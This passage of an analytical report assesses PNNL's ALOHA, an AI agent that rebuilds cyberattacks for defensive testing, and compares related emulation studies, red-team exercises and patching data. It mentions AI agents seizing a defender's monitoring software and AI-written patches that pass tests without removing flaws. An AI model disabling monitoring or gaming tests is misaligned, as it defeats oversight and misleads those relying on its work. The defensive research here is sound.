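Anthropic's version is the most likely. Since ALOHA repairs an attack while running it, there may be little difference between reconstructing a sequence and completing it. PNNL's broader claim would be true only if people changed the plant's defences within the same three hours, and none of the accounts mentions any such change. If people did make changes, PNNL has undersold its result by not describing them.

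No version of the hours figure includes the preparation. Before the test, PNNL's team had written the scaffold and its tools, including at least one for a step in this attack, and other engineers had built the plant. The manual baseline does include building the test environment. A fair comparison would count that work on both sides or on neither.

### Minutes, an hour or three hours

Coverage of ALOHA differs on how fast it is, partly because PNNL's release gives two figures. The release opens with "minutes instead of weeks", but a later heading reads "Defense in hours, not weeks". insideHPC's *PNNL Enlists GenAI for Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reproduces much of the release. *PNNL develops generative AI tool to outpace hackers*, in the medical laboratory magazine MLO, gives the time as hours, as does SIGNAL. Axios describes the weeks of manual scripting but gives no time for ALOHA.

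The claim of "minutes" has the least support. In the release it applies to "complex operations", which doesn't necessarily mean whole attacks, and Truong had earlier spoken of setting up a simulation in minutes. Both statements could refer to the time Claude needs to turn a description into a plan, or to a short attack. PNNL hasn't reported a test in which ALOHA rebuilt a 100-step attack in minutes.

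AI systems can finish smaller jobs in minutes. Choi and colleagues' system averaged about 23 minutes per report, but the attacks were far shorter than PNNL's. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, more recent AI agents got from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). We can't infer from either result how long ALOHA takes.

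The "hour" figure comes from Willis's remark about Conti and applies just to the Conti playbook. Only the three-hour figure comes from a test whose place, season and model are known, so it is the best figure to use for ALOHA's speed on a complex attack.

### What the numbers imply

PNNL has not given a breakdown of the three hours or the weeks. The calculations below are this report's own, based on the published figures and a few assumptions.

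The attack had more than 100 steps and took three hours, an average of slightly less than 1.8 minutes per step. In the release, Truong said that a small action "might take a millisecond for ALOHA but several minutes for a person". At a millisecond each, 100 actions would take a tenth of a second, so the millisecond can only be the time needed to start a command that is ready to run. Nearly all of the three hours must have been spent on other things, such as Claude working out what to do, the target machines responding, and retrying failed steps.

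If a person takes five minutes per step, which is one reading of Truong's "several minutes", a hundred steps would take 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. ALOHA took three hours, so it would be less than three times as fast. At ten minutes per step, the person would need about 17 hours, which is still only two long days.

So most of the weeks that manual reconstruction takes must go on research, scripting and repair rather than on carrying out the steps. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and at five minutes a step, execution would take only about a tenth of that. Two weeks allow 48 minutes for every step, and four allow 96. Either is a plausible amount of time to look up how an attacker did something, write a program for it and get it to work.

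If ALOHA saves weeks, it does so by taking over the research, scripting and repair, so Truong's comparison of milliseconds with minutes is irrelevant. PNNL's preparation also matters more, because ALOHA didn't have to script any tools that the researchers wrote before the test. This would hardly matter if they had written tools for five of the 100 steps, but if they had written tools for 60, a human expert with the same tools might have finished in days.

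The speed-up also depends on what "weeks" means:

| Time by hand | Hours | Speed-up with ALOHA at three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks of 40 hours | 80 | about 27 times |
| Four working weeks of 40 hours | 160 | about 53 times |
| Two calendar weeks | 336 | 112 times |
| Four calendar weeks | 672 | 224 times |

The same claim can therefore yield a speed-up of 27 or of 224. Working hours are the better measure for someone who pays for the labour. Calendar time matters more to a utility that has just heard about an attack on its neighbour and wants to know whether it is next, but that time should include preparing the test network for ALOHA. If a team of three does the manual work, the labour triples but the wait doesn't. Nobody has reported how many people supervised ALOHA or how often they intervened.

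### What a run might cost

Anthropic's *Claude 4* lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4. At that price, the million tokens that PNNL reported for "one test" would have cost $15.

This is less than the full bill, because customers also pay $3 per million tokens for the text that Claude reads. An agent reads a lot, since the scaffold typically resends the instructions and much of the record so far at each step. PNNL hasn't reported how many tokens Claude read. In the system of Choi and colleagues, Claude read about four tokens for every one it wrote, and the same ratio here would add $12, for a total of $27. With a hundred tokens read for every one written, the total would be $315. PNNL may have paid a different amount, since Anthropic was its partner in the project.

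The million tokens may not come from the water plant test, since PNNL mentions them in a different part of the release without naming the test. If Claude wrote them all in a single three-hour run of that test, it would have averaged about 93 tokens per second and roughly 10,000 tokens per step of the attack. That is a lot for one agent that also has to wait for the target machines to respond. Several copies of Claude may have worked at the same time, the million may be a total for several runs, or PNNL may have been describing another test.

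Tokens are a small part of the cost. One specialist who supervises a run for three hours at $250 an hour costs $750, or 50 times the $15 for a million output tokens. Developing ALOHA and providing the test platform also cost money. PNNL can spread its development costs over every attack that ALOHA rebuilds, so ALOHA was probably more expensive than manual work for the first few attacks but should be far cheaper by the hundredth. Saving tens of thousands of dollars per attack is realistic only for people who get ALOHA ready-made and already have somewhere to run it.

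### How much weight the result can bear

The largest weakness is that nobody timed a person doing the same job. A proper comparison would give human experts the same description, plant and prepared tools, and time how long they took to get the attack running. Ideally, some of them would use Caldera, as a well-equipped team without ALOHA would. Until someone does this, "weeks" rests on the experience of people who built ALOHA and want it to succeed. They may be right, but they are not the most neutral judges of how tedious the manual work was.

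Without published success rates, it is also unclear whether three hours was the typical, average or best time. A tool that finished in three hours on nine runs out of ten would be much more useful than one that did so once and got stuck on the rest. Three hours would also be less impressive if ALOHA skipped the steps it could not do. Anthropic and PNNL wrote the two main accounts, and both benefit from a good result. The only large test was on a plant that belongs to the laboratory that built ALOHA.

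Even so, the result should be taken seriously, because small failure rates compound over 100 steps. If each step depended on the one before and worked 99% of the time, a 100-step attack would finish in only 37% of attempts. At 95% per step, it would finish in fewer than one attempt in 100. Real attacks often include steps that nothing else depends on, so a single failure doesn't always stop them. But if ALOHA did complete the sequence, as SIGNAL reports, either its steps were extremely reliable or it was good at recovering from failures. The public accounts of how it recovered make the second explanation more likely.

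The claim also has a lot of room for error. Even if PNNL has badly overestimated the manual work, and a good team with the right tools would need two working days instead of two weeks, ALOHA would still be about five times as fast. For ALOHA to offer no gain in speed, an expert would have to research, script, run and repair more than 100 steps in a single morning, which hardly anyone in the field thinks is possible. The exact multiple is unknown, but it is believable that an AI agent can do most of this work in an afternoon, especially since Anthropic has released several better models since the one PNNL used.

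## How closely an AI reconstruction matches the original attack

PNNL has published no figures on ALOHA's fidelity, so nobody outside the team can tell how closely its three-hour attack matched the original. The closest published study is by Choi and colleagues, whose system also combines LLMs with Caldera. Their best reconstructions contained only about half of the techniques in the original threat reports, yet all 11 attacks reached their goals, which suggests that an attack can work well without closely matching the original.

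### Running, succeeding and matching

A reconstruction can have three results that are easily confused: its steps run, it reaches the attack's goal, and it reproduces what the attacker did. Suppose a threat report describes a gang that logged in with a stolen password, created a new administrator account and used it to copy a customer database. A reconstruction could run every step without an error and still copy an empty folder, because nobody had put the database on the test server. It could also reach the goal through an existing administrator account, and so leave out the gang's most noticeable step. Or it could do exactly what the gang did until the security software blocked the new account. This last run doesn't reach the goal, but it is the most faithful of the three and probably the most useful to the defender, because it shows that the defence works against this gang.

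ALOHA's best-known recovery is a success only by some of these standards. According to Anthropic, Claude accomplished its goal after replacing PNNL's unreliable Windows tool with another known method. This helps defenders looking for weaknesses, since those who had blocked only the first method would learn about the second.

A reconstruction that substitutes a different method for the original one may not help a defender who is testing a detector. If the plant's operators had written an alarm for the original method, it would not go off, because that behaviour never took place, and they might wrongly conclude that the alarm was broken. If a different alarm caught the substitute, they might wrongly conclude that they would have caught the original attack.

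The substitute differed from the plan only in its procedure, the most detailed level of description. The tactic, gaining higher privileges, stayed the same, and so did the technique, because ATT&CK puts the various ways of bypassing this Windows feature under one heading. The main published fidelity scores all count techniques, so the substitution would be a perfect match under any of them. Claude's method could even have been closer to a real attack than PNNL's tool was, since nobody has named an original to compare them with.

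If an attacker's mistakes can serve as a signature, as Willis suggested to SIGNAL Media about the Conti playbook, automatic repair will also tend to erase that signature. Suppose a gang's manual has 50 commands and five don't work. A perfect copy would have an execution success rate of 90%, while a tool that corrected the five mistakes would score 100% but produce a less accurate copy. PNNL hasn't said whether a user can tell ALOHA to keep an attacker's mistakes.

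### The closest published measurements

Choi and colleagues worked from 11 Korean reports on real intrusions, published between 2020 and 2024. The cases included ransomware, attacks on websites and the surveillance of an individual. An LLM reads a report, lists what the attacker was trying to do, and turns this list into concrete steps for a test network that a person has described in a separate document. Caldera runs the steps, and the LLM revises those that fail. The researchers ran four LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast) five times each on every report, for a total of 220 runs.

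The test network had up to three Windows machines and no internet connection. Five of the 11 attacks needed only one machine. The researchers switched off security software such as Windows Defender because they wanted to measure the quality of the reconstructions, not the strength of the defences. That is reasonable, but it means the results don't show whether any of the attacks would get past working antivirus software. The researchers also checked the machines against a Korean government security checklist. The average pass rate was 91%, and they concluded that the network was adequately secured. This seems generous, since the failed items included firewalls and antivirus software.

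Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the closest copies, with these averages:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps per attack | about 27 |
| Steps that ran at the first attempt | 69.63% |
| Steps that ran after repair | 84.22% |
| Precision | 73.95% |
| Recall | 52.48% |
| F1 | 60.50% |
| Time to write and repair the attack | about 3.3 minutes |
| Total time, including running it | about 23 minutes |
| LLM cost per report | $0.35 |

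Precision is the share of the reconstruction's techniques that also appear in the threat report, and recall is the share of the report's techniques that also appear in the reconstruction. A reconstruction with one correct technique and nothing else would have perfect precision but very low recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

Choi and colleagues give the counts for one reconstruction, based on a report about a phishing campaign. The reconstruction and the report had 19 techniques in common. Another 2 appeared only in the reconstruction, and 35 appeared only in the report. So the reconstruction had 21 techniques in total and the report had 54:

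- Precision = 19 / 21 = 0.90
- Recall = 19 / 54 = 0.35
- F1 = (2 × 19) / (21 + 54) = 0.51

Nearly everything this reconstruction did was in the report, but it left out almost two thirds of what the report described. Recall averaged about 42% over five runs on the same report, so this run missed more than usual. The same model can evidently produce noticeably different reconstructions of one attack.

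Results also varied between reports. Average recall ranged from 37%, for a targeted ransomware operation, to 70%, for a report on how one attacker used malicious software. Precision ranged from 54% to 95%. (The overall F1 of 60.50% is the average of the 11 reports' scores. Calculating it from the average precision and recall gives a slightly higher 61.4%.)

The time and cost are low. Running the steps took about 17 of the 23 minutes, and the LLM took about half a minute to revise the ones that failed. These figures exclude the work of the person who described the test network and prepared its machines, accounts and files. The researchers didn't ask a human expert to rebuild the same attacks, so there is no human score for comparison.

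The fidelity scores may be too high. The LLM labels its own steps with ATT&CK techniques, and the score compares those labels with the ones in the threat report. A correct label doesn't guarantee that the step did what the attacker did. About 5% of the steps had labels that don't exist in ATT&CK. Where a real action is impossible, the system allows a placeholder, which can run without an error and count as a match. Choi and colleagues don't report how many placeholders there were. The score also doesn't account for order, so an attack with all the right techniques in the wrong sequence would get a perfect score.

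### How the attacks succeeded with half the techniques missing

Choi and colleagues count an attack as having reached its goal if their system generated a step that matched the attacker's final aim and that step ran. That aim was usually to copy data out of the network, and sometimes to encrypt it.

An attacker needs relatively little to do either. Copying files out, for example, requires a foothold on a machine, permission to read the files and somewhere to send them. A long threat report also describes how the intruders researched the victim, hid their activity and made sure they could come back. Those steps matter to someone who wants to stay in a network for months, but most of them are unnecessary in a 23-minute test. The researchers had also prepared the services and shared folders that each attack relied on. In one case, the attack reached its goal even though about 31% of the steps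 still failed after repair.

Recall was low partly because the system gives each step exactly one technique label, which limits how many techniques a short reconstruction can include. The phishing report lists 54 techniques, and the reconstructions based on it had 29 steps on average. Even if every step had carried a different, correct label, recall could not have gone much above 54%.

This also explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most reliable steps but the least faithful reconstructions. After repair, 87.86% of its steps ran, the highest rate of the four models, but its attacks averaged only 13.3 steps and its F1 of 42.58% was the lowest. Execution success rate alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for emulation.

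Choi and colleagues say the reconstruction included some of the missing techniques but merged them into others. For instance, ATT&CK lists gathering stolen files in one place and compressing them as separate techniques, but the reconstruction did both in its compression step. The researchers suggest that this resembles "knowledge overshadowing", in which an LLM's more prominent knowledge crowds out the less prominent. The rule of one label per step seems a simpler explanation for at least some of these cases, because a step that uses two techniques can be credited with only one.

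The reply is fair, but it is unclear how much of the gap it explains. If the reconstruction had absorbed 10 of the 35 missing techniques, counting them as matches would raise its recall from 35% to 54%. The researchers don't say how many it absorbed, and they accept that others were really absent, including a hidden backdoor on a web server and a search for passwords stored in files. Absorption can also matter to a defender, because a detector that looks for files being gathered in one folder won't get a proper test if the reconstruction compresses them from their original locations.

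### AURORA and the problem of chance matches

Before this study, the leading system for turning threat reports into attacks was AURORA, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Sands to Mansions*. AURORA relies more on planning than on an LLM's judgement. Its library holds 5,555 actions taken from existing attack tools. For each action, an LLM works out what must be true before it can run and what will be true afterwards. A conventional planning program then chains actions together so that earlier ones make later ones possible, favouring actions that resemble those in the threat report.

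Wang and colleagues tested how much a threat report's guidance matters by having AURORA build two attacks for each of 50 reports, one with the guidance and one without it. The guided attacks contained an average of 16.98 techniques from the report, compared with 13.02 for the unguided ones.

More than three quarters of the matches therefore appeared even when AURORA didn't use the report. Attackers share many techniques, so almost any long attack will resemble almost any threat report. This makes the scores in the Korean study harder to interpret. Some of the 52% recall would probably remain if the researchers compared each reconstruction with the wrong report, but they don't give a figure.

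AURORA's developers also measured whether an attack's steps belong together, which counting techniques does not show. In a real theft, the intruder sends out the data collected earlier, but a careless emulation may collect some files and then send out different ones. Wang and colleagues found that 99.4% of AURORA's steps used or affected something, such as a file or a process, that other steps also involved. The figure was 93.4% for attacks that MITRE's experts had written by hand and 54.6% for Caldera's ready-made profiles.

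But a coherent attack can still be mostly invented. The researchers knew three steps of an attack by Silver Fox, a group active since 2024, and AURORA added nine more to complete it. The result may be a good test of a company's defences, but three quarters of its steps came from AURORA. When a report names malicious software that AURORA doesn't have, it uses a similar tool instead. As with ALOHA's replaced step, the technique may stay the same while the procedure changes.

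Choi and colleagues compared their system, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, with AURORA on ten reports from AURORA's collection:

| Average | AURORA | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per attack | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Steps that ran | 60.72% | 65.17% |
| Precision | 28.25% | 27.31% |
| Recall | 23.85% | 34.71% |
| F1 | 26.07% | 30.57% |

The newer system did slightly better overall, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence that it is better. It had the higher F1 score on six reports and the lower on four, and its own developers ran the comparison.

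The two teams also disagree about what AURORA does when a step fails. Choi and colleagues write that it moves on to the next step, while Wang and colleagues write that it drops the failed action and plans another way through that stage of the attack. This may be because Choi's team tested finished attack scripts that AURORA's developers had released, and those scripts may not include the planner.

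More importantly, both systems did badly on the reports in AURORA's collection. With the same model, the newer system's F1 fell from 60.50% on the Korean reports to 30.57% on AURORA's, which average 5,561 words, compared with 30,840 for the Korean ones. Choi and colleagues think the lack of detail caused more steps to fail at first, and it probably hurt fidelity as well. A fidelity score seems to depend on the threat report at least as much as on the tool.

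### The computers are part of the attack

Even a complete list of techniques doesn't show what kind of network the attack took place on. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) found in *AutoSUT* that defenders could get very little of this information from the structured data behind ATT&CK. ATT&CK has a field for a technique's system requirements, but it was empty for all 691 techniques they examined. Of the software entries, 97.6% gave no version. Only 9.6% of the recorded attack campaigns mentioned a specific, catalogued vulnerability.

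The researchers then built several different test systems that all fitted the recorded facts about a campaign. In some cases, the same attack worked on services with quite different structures, so there may be no single correct environment for a reconstruction to match. Barbieri and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds a test system state which parts come from the evidence and which they chose themselves.

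Their figures apply to structured data. A good written report, like the Korean ones, can contain much more about the victim's machines. But investigators often leave out such details to protect the victim, so somebody has to invent them. At best, ALOHA's water plant test could show how an attack would unfold on PNNL's model plant, which may differ from how the original attack unfolded.

### Traces that give an emulator away

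A reconstruction can use the right techniques on the right machines and still leave different logs from the original attack. In *AttackMate*, Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues (2026) compared the traces left by Caldera with those left by AttackMate, a tool they built to behave more like a person at a keyboard. They ran three short scenarios with each tool: gaining higher privileges, capturing network traffic and moving to another machine.

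The target runs a small Caldera program that wouldn't be there in a real attack. In the logs, the attack's commands appear to come from this program instead of the account the attacker had supposedly taken over. Caldera also can't easily type into a program that is waiting for input, so the researchers had to use workarounds that left other odd traces. In one run, two commands arrived less than a tenth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person.

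This matters for ALOHA, which also uses Caldera. If a company's alarm reacts to Caldera's program, the company may mistakenly believe it has detected the attack. Landauer and colleagues add that testers usually have to switch off the target's antivirus software to run such programs, which makes the target less like a real machine.

The evidence is suggestive, but the study was small and no human attackers took part. The researchers judged realism by their own expectations of what a human would do. They deliberately used Caldera in the most straightforward way, and accept that a skilled user could make its traces look much more natural. They cite an earlier study of another automated tool, Lore, in which participants in cyber exercises couldn't tell its attacks from those of a human team. Real attackers also automate some of their work, so very rapid commands don't always come from an emulator.

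### Imitating a named group

Defenders may also want to know how a particular group would attack them, without having a specific incident in mind. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can show them this. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled group that often works for a government.) They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on ATT&CK's profiles of five groups: three linked to Russia, one to China and one to North Korea. The agents attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and one on a pair of organisations in a military exercise. An AI defender had half an hour to prepare. The five groups, two networks and two defender models made 20 experiments.

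The agents compromised the company network in all ten attempts. They made almost no progress on the military one, where strict separation between parts of the network kept them out. On the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. The share was highest for the imitation of Russia's APT29 (33 of 41 techniques) and lowest for that of North Korea's Lazarus Group (21 of 38).

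The agents did much worse on coverage than on precision. Across all experiments, they used 4% to 34% of the techniques in a group's profile that were possible on these networks. None of them managed the tailored phishing emails, custom malware or careful covering of tracks that some of these groups are known for.

The early stages were nearly identical whichever group the agent was imitating. Every agent scanned the network, looked for services and tried to guess passwords. Differences between the groups appeared only later, if the agent got that far. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents also took over the defender's monitoring software, a step that was not in any of the profiles.

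Balassone and colleagues conclude that an agent can imitate a group well enough for analysts to mistake it for the real one, but the precision figures don't support so strong a claim. The profiles contain many techniques that other groups also use, so an agent could score well without imitating any particular group. Scoring each attack against the other four groups' profiles would show how much of the match was specific to the assigned group. The researchers themselves write that the agents' behaviour had little resemblance to the assigned profiles and was "too generic" to tell one group from another. The agents seem to have behaved more like penetration testers who had read about a group than like the group itself.

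The study has other limits. It used one attacking model and, for the main experiments, one scaffold. The same LLM that carried out the attacks also wrote the first draft of the analysis, though a person checked it against the logs.

### Why these figures can't be applied to ALOHA

The 52% recall from the Korean study may not apply to ALOHA, even though both systems use a Claude model and Caldera. ALOHA's water plant test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and an attack nearly four times as long. PNNL's experts had also written some of the tools in advance, which could make ALOHA more faithful if they copied a real attacker's methods and less faithful if they chose whatever worked. The plant also had industrial controllers rather than the ordinary Windows machines used in the Korean study.

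ALOHA's input may matter most. The Korean reports were long, detailed and already organised by ATT&CK technique. PNNL says only that ALOHA reconstructs an attack from a report, and its researchers have described inputs ranging from one sentence to an entire manual. A single system's F1 score can halve when the reports change, so there is little point in applying another system's score to ALOHA, whose input is unknown.

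The other studies resemble PNNL's work even less. AURORA chooses from a fixed library, *Synthetic APTs* measured imitation of groups rather than of particular attacks, and the AttackMate comparison used human-written Caldera scripts. ALOHA may leave traces similar to those of the scripts, depending on how much of its work goes through Caldera, which PNNL hasn't explained.

PNNL could probably produce its own figures easily by listing the techniques in the original description, labelling the ones in ALOHA's log, and comparing the two lists. Ideally, someone who had not worked on ALOHA would do the labelling and separately note every step where ALOHA used the right technique differently from the attacker.

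## Whether faster reconstruction leads to better defence

The argument that ALOHA makes organisations safer rests on four claims:

- Defenders have to replicate an attack to be sure of stopping it.
- Replication takes so long that it holds them back.
- ALOHA does most of that work within hours.
- Defenders turn the time they save into better protection.

The claim that ALOHA saves time is probably the safest, since even a much smaller saving than PNNL reports would matter to a team that now waits weeks. The weakest claim is that it improves protection. Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests that organisations find problems faster than they deal with them, so quick tests help most when they also speed up repairs.

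### Defences that need no replay

The main objection to Truong's "need to replicate" is that ordinary defences can do a lot on their own. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued that companies already have defences against even the fastest attacks and that none of these defences require AI.

Hutchins's main example is an intruder who has taken over one office computer and searches it for an administrator's password, or for a scrambled version that other machines will accept instead. One Windows feature can move these secrets to a protected area that the intruder can't reach. Another gives every machine a different administrator password, so one stolen password no longer opens them all. Companies can also stop office computers from connecting directly to each other, give each account only the privileges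 it needs, install patches, and ask for a second proof of identity at login. An administrator can do all this without reading a threat report, and it also helps against attacks that nobody has described yet.

However, Hutchins criticises AI products that respond to alerts, not tools like ALOHA. Hutchins also recommends giving a red team access to a workstation and practising how to stop it from reaching an attacker's usual goals. Some red teams try to win by any means, which Hutchins warns prepares a company for attacks it will probably never face, and Hutchins urges them to simulate real threats instead. This is close to the argument for adversary emulation. Hutchins and Truong differ mostly about what to do first, and Hutchins seems right about that, since a company doesn't need an AI agent to find out that it uses one administrator password everywhere.

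Hutchins's claim in the essay that most attackers were not adopting generative AI may already be dated. At the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described intrusions by attackers who use AI agent frameworks. The claim may still be true of most attackers, and the essay's advice doesn't depend on it, since the same defences work whether or not AI is speeding the attackers up.

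### What a replay adds

Truong could reply that a defence can work in general and still fail in a particular network. Somebody may have exempted an old server from it, or an alarm may be set to detect the wrong thing.

*Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Botelho, 2026) gives a small example. Botelho, an engineer at the security company LimaCharlie, had Claude write eight detection rules from an analysis of a piece of malware, then ran the malware on a test machine. Four of the rules did not trigger, and Botelho learned this only by running the malware. Claude investigated and revised them, and then all eight worked. The rented computers cost about $0.36. This was a vendor's demonstration of its own product, and it shows only that the revised rules catch the malware Claude revised them against.

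Defenders often don't need to replay a whole attack, though. To find out whether two parts of a network are separate, an administrator can try to connect from one to the other. A full replay is more useful when the danger lies in how the steps combine, such as when a password stolen in step 5 opens a server that the attacker reaches in step 60. But a replay can't test a defence against a step that the reconstruction leaves out, which is probably a serious limit, judging by other tools' fidelity scores.

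### Two organisations that CISA attacked

In August 2026, CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations that had asked for a test, a government body and a water-sector organisation. The attackers used similar methods on both, but only the water organisation noticed (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*).

At the government body, CISA's team sent deceptive emails from an internal address, took over four workstations and reached sensitive business systems. It then read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion, and no one had.

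The government body's security tools had raised alerts. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe, obscured them. Analysts dismissed one real alert as false because they couldn't work out who owned the server it came from. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that the organisation had several security teams that used different tools and couldn't see each other's systems. It had no written rules for escalating problems, so analysts waited when they were unsure.

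The water utility's staff took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the three workstations that CISA had reached. Hutchins cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. All three of the utility's responses were faster than that average, but slower than the fastest intruder on record, who took 27 seconds.

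CISA then asked the utility's staff to let its team in to see what an undetected intruder could have done. The team took control of the utility's Windows network and gained access to every employee's email. It also reached a machine on the border of the operational technology network, but that machine had no outbound internet access, and the defenders isolated it. The utility was much better at noticing intruders than at limiting what they could do once inside.

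The government body's failure casts doubt on the view that defenders are held back by the difficulty of replicating attacks. If it had run ALOHA on an offline copy of its network, the attack would have set off the same alerts, with few false alarms to hide them because nobody does ordinary work on a test network. The defenders might well have recorded the attack as "detected" and still missed the real one. CISA concluded that detection tools are "only as effective as the people, processes, and procedures supporting them", and an offline replay mainly tests the tools.

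But both organisations had technical weaknesses, such as passwords stored in plain text, that replaying the attack on an accurate copy might have exposed. ALOHA could have repeated the attack after each fix, which a visiting team of experts can rarely do. The exercise is also good evidence for testing in general, because the government body learned of its problems only when CISA told it.

### When repair is the slow part

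Finding a weakness doesn't protect anyone until someone deals with it. The gap between finding software flaws and fixing them became very visible in 2026 in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models to do both.

According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by 2 November and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 5,276. The software's maintainers had received 4,866 of these without a fix appearing in the ledger, and only 217 were marked as fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings in the eight weeks after 8 September,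 but only 15 fixes.

The ledger undercounts fixes. Garrity found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) also points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Some reports also need no fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Even with generous allowances for all this, the people fixing the flaws have fallen far behind.

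Companies are also slow to install fixes that already exist. According to CyberScoop, a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws. The two studies evidently measured different things, but in both, patching typically took weeks or months rather than hours.

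Suppose a company spends three weeks reconstructing an attack and then 43 days patching the flaw behind it, 64 days in all. If ALOHA cuts the three weeks to three hours, the total falls by about a third. If patching takes 87 days instead, the total falls by about a fifth. These reductions apply only if the company waits for the replay before it starts patching, which would usually be unwise. If it does both at once, a faster replay doesn't get the flaw patched any sooner.

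Hutchins makes a similar point about attacks in progress. If an organisation takes 30 minutes to contain an intruder who needs 29 to move on, software that raises the alarm in a millisecond makes no difference.

Speed matters more for stopgaps. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Rapid7. A company that needs 43 days to patch therefore has to protect itself some other way in the meantime, perhaps with a new alarm or by blocking certain connections. A three-hour replay could show whether the stopgap works while it still matters, which a three-week replay usually could not. This is probably the best argument for ALOHA's speed. But ALOHA needs a description of the attack, and in the first few days there may be only a description of the flaw.

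### The plan to test patches

PNNL's team plans to have ALOHA start from the flaw itself, which it hopes will get around this. Willis told Axios that such a test would also show how severe the flaw is on a particular system. The work builds on findings from a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held at the DEF CON hacker convention.

Such a tool might help with the backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". If ALOHA can exploit a candidate, the flaw is real and the maintainers would know to fix it first. If ALOHA fails, the flaw may still be real, so a person would still have to check it or accept the risk.

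Truong told SIGNAL Media that when a vendor has already patched the software, the team wants to know whether the fix works and whether there is "a way to get around it that we have not accounted for".

Attackers may be able to get around a fix, particularly if an AI wrote it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws, with varying instructions and varying amounts of correct information. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying problem.

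A patch that blocked only one known attack would pass a test that strictly replayed that attack. ALOHA tends to try another method when one fails, which is a drawback in faithful emulation but useful here because it could expose routes the patch leaves open. PNNL has not published any results from this work, so it is unclear how many of those routes ALOHA would find.

The team's idea of having ALOHA write the fixes seems riskier. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide a flaw than to fix it. Newer models may do better than the two they tested. But if the same model writes a patch and then attacks it, the model may well overlook the same attack route both times. A test by a different model or a person would be more convincing.

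### Small teams and shared attacks

A small organisation that has never paid anyone to rebuild an attack would be choosing between a replay with ALOHA and no replay, so the price matters more than the hours saved. The case for ALOHA may be stronger for such an organisation than for a large company, which can already hire experts.

Justin Turner, a consultant and director in Protiviti's security and privacy practice, told IT Brew by email that full-scale emulation has "historically been out of reach" for smaller teams, and that a platform like ALOHA could let them assess their own defences more often and more realistically. Turner also thinks manufacturers and energy companies could benefit from tailoring attacks to their own control systems. This is one of the few outside opinions on ALOHA, but it is about the tool's potential, and IT Brew does not report that Turner had used it.

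A small team also needs time to act on what it learns. In *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, credits the utility's success in CISA's tests to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act fast, rather than to a bigger budget. It argues that for small, stretched teams, that knowledge and authority matter more than how many security tools they own.

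If ALOHA shows that 12 of an attack's 100 steps went unnoticed, a utility's only IT person has 12 more gaps to fix. It is still better to know about them, especially if ALOHA's suggested defences show which to fix first. But a utility that hasn't yet separated its office network from its pump controls should probably do that before it builds a test network.

Companies now mostly keep their expensive reconstructions to themselves. They might share more if reconstructions cost a small fraction of what they do now, because they would be giving away much less. Recipients would have to adapt the attack to their own machines, and Willis says in PNNL's release that ALOHA can do this too.

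Expense is only one reason victims stay silent, however. They may also worry about embarrassment, lawsuits or revealing how their networks work, and a working attack is dangerous to share. If anyone with ALOHA can rebuild an attack in an afternoon, they need only a good description from the victim. The system of Choi and colleagues produced much poorer copies from short reports than from long ones. A utility might therefore help its neighbours more by publishing a detailed account of an intrusion than by sharing a finished reconstruction, but ALOHA doesn't make those accounts any easier to write.

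### MERU has reached daily use

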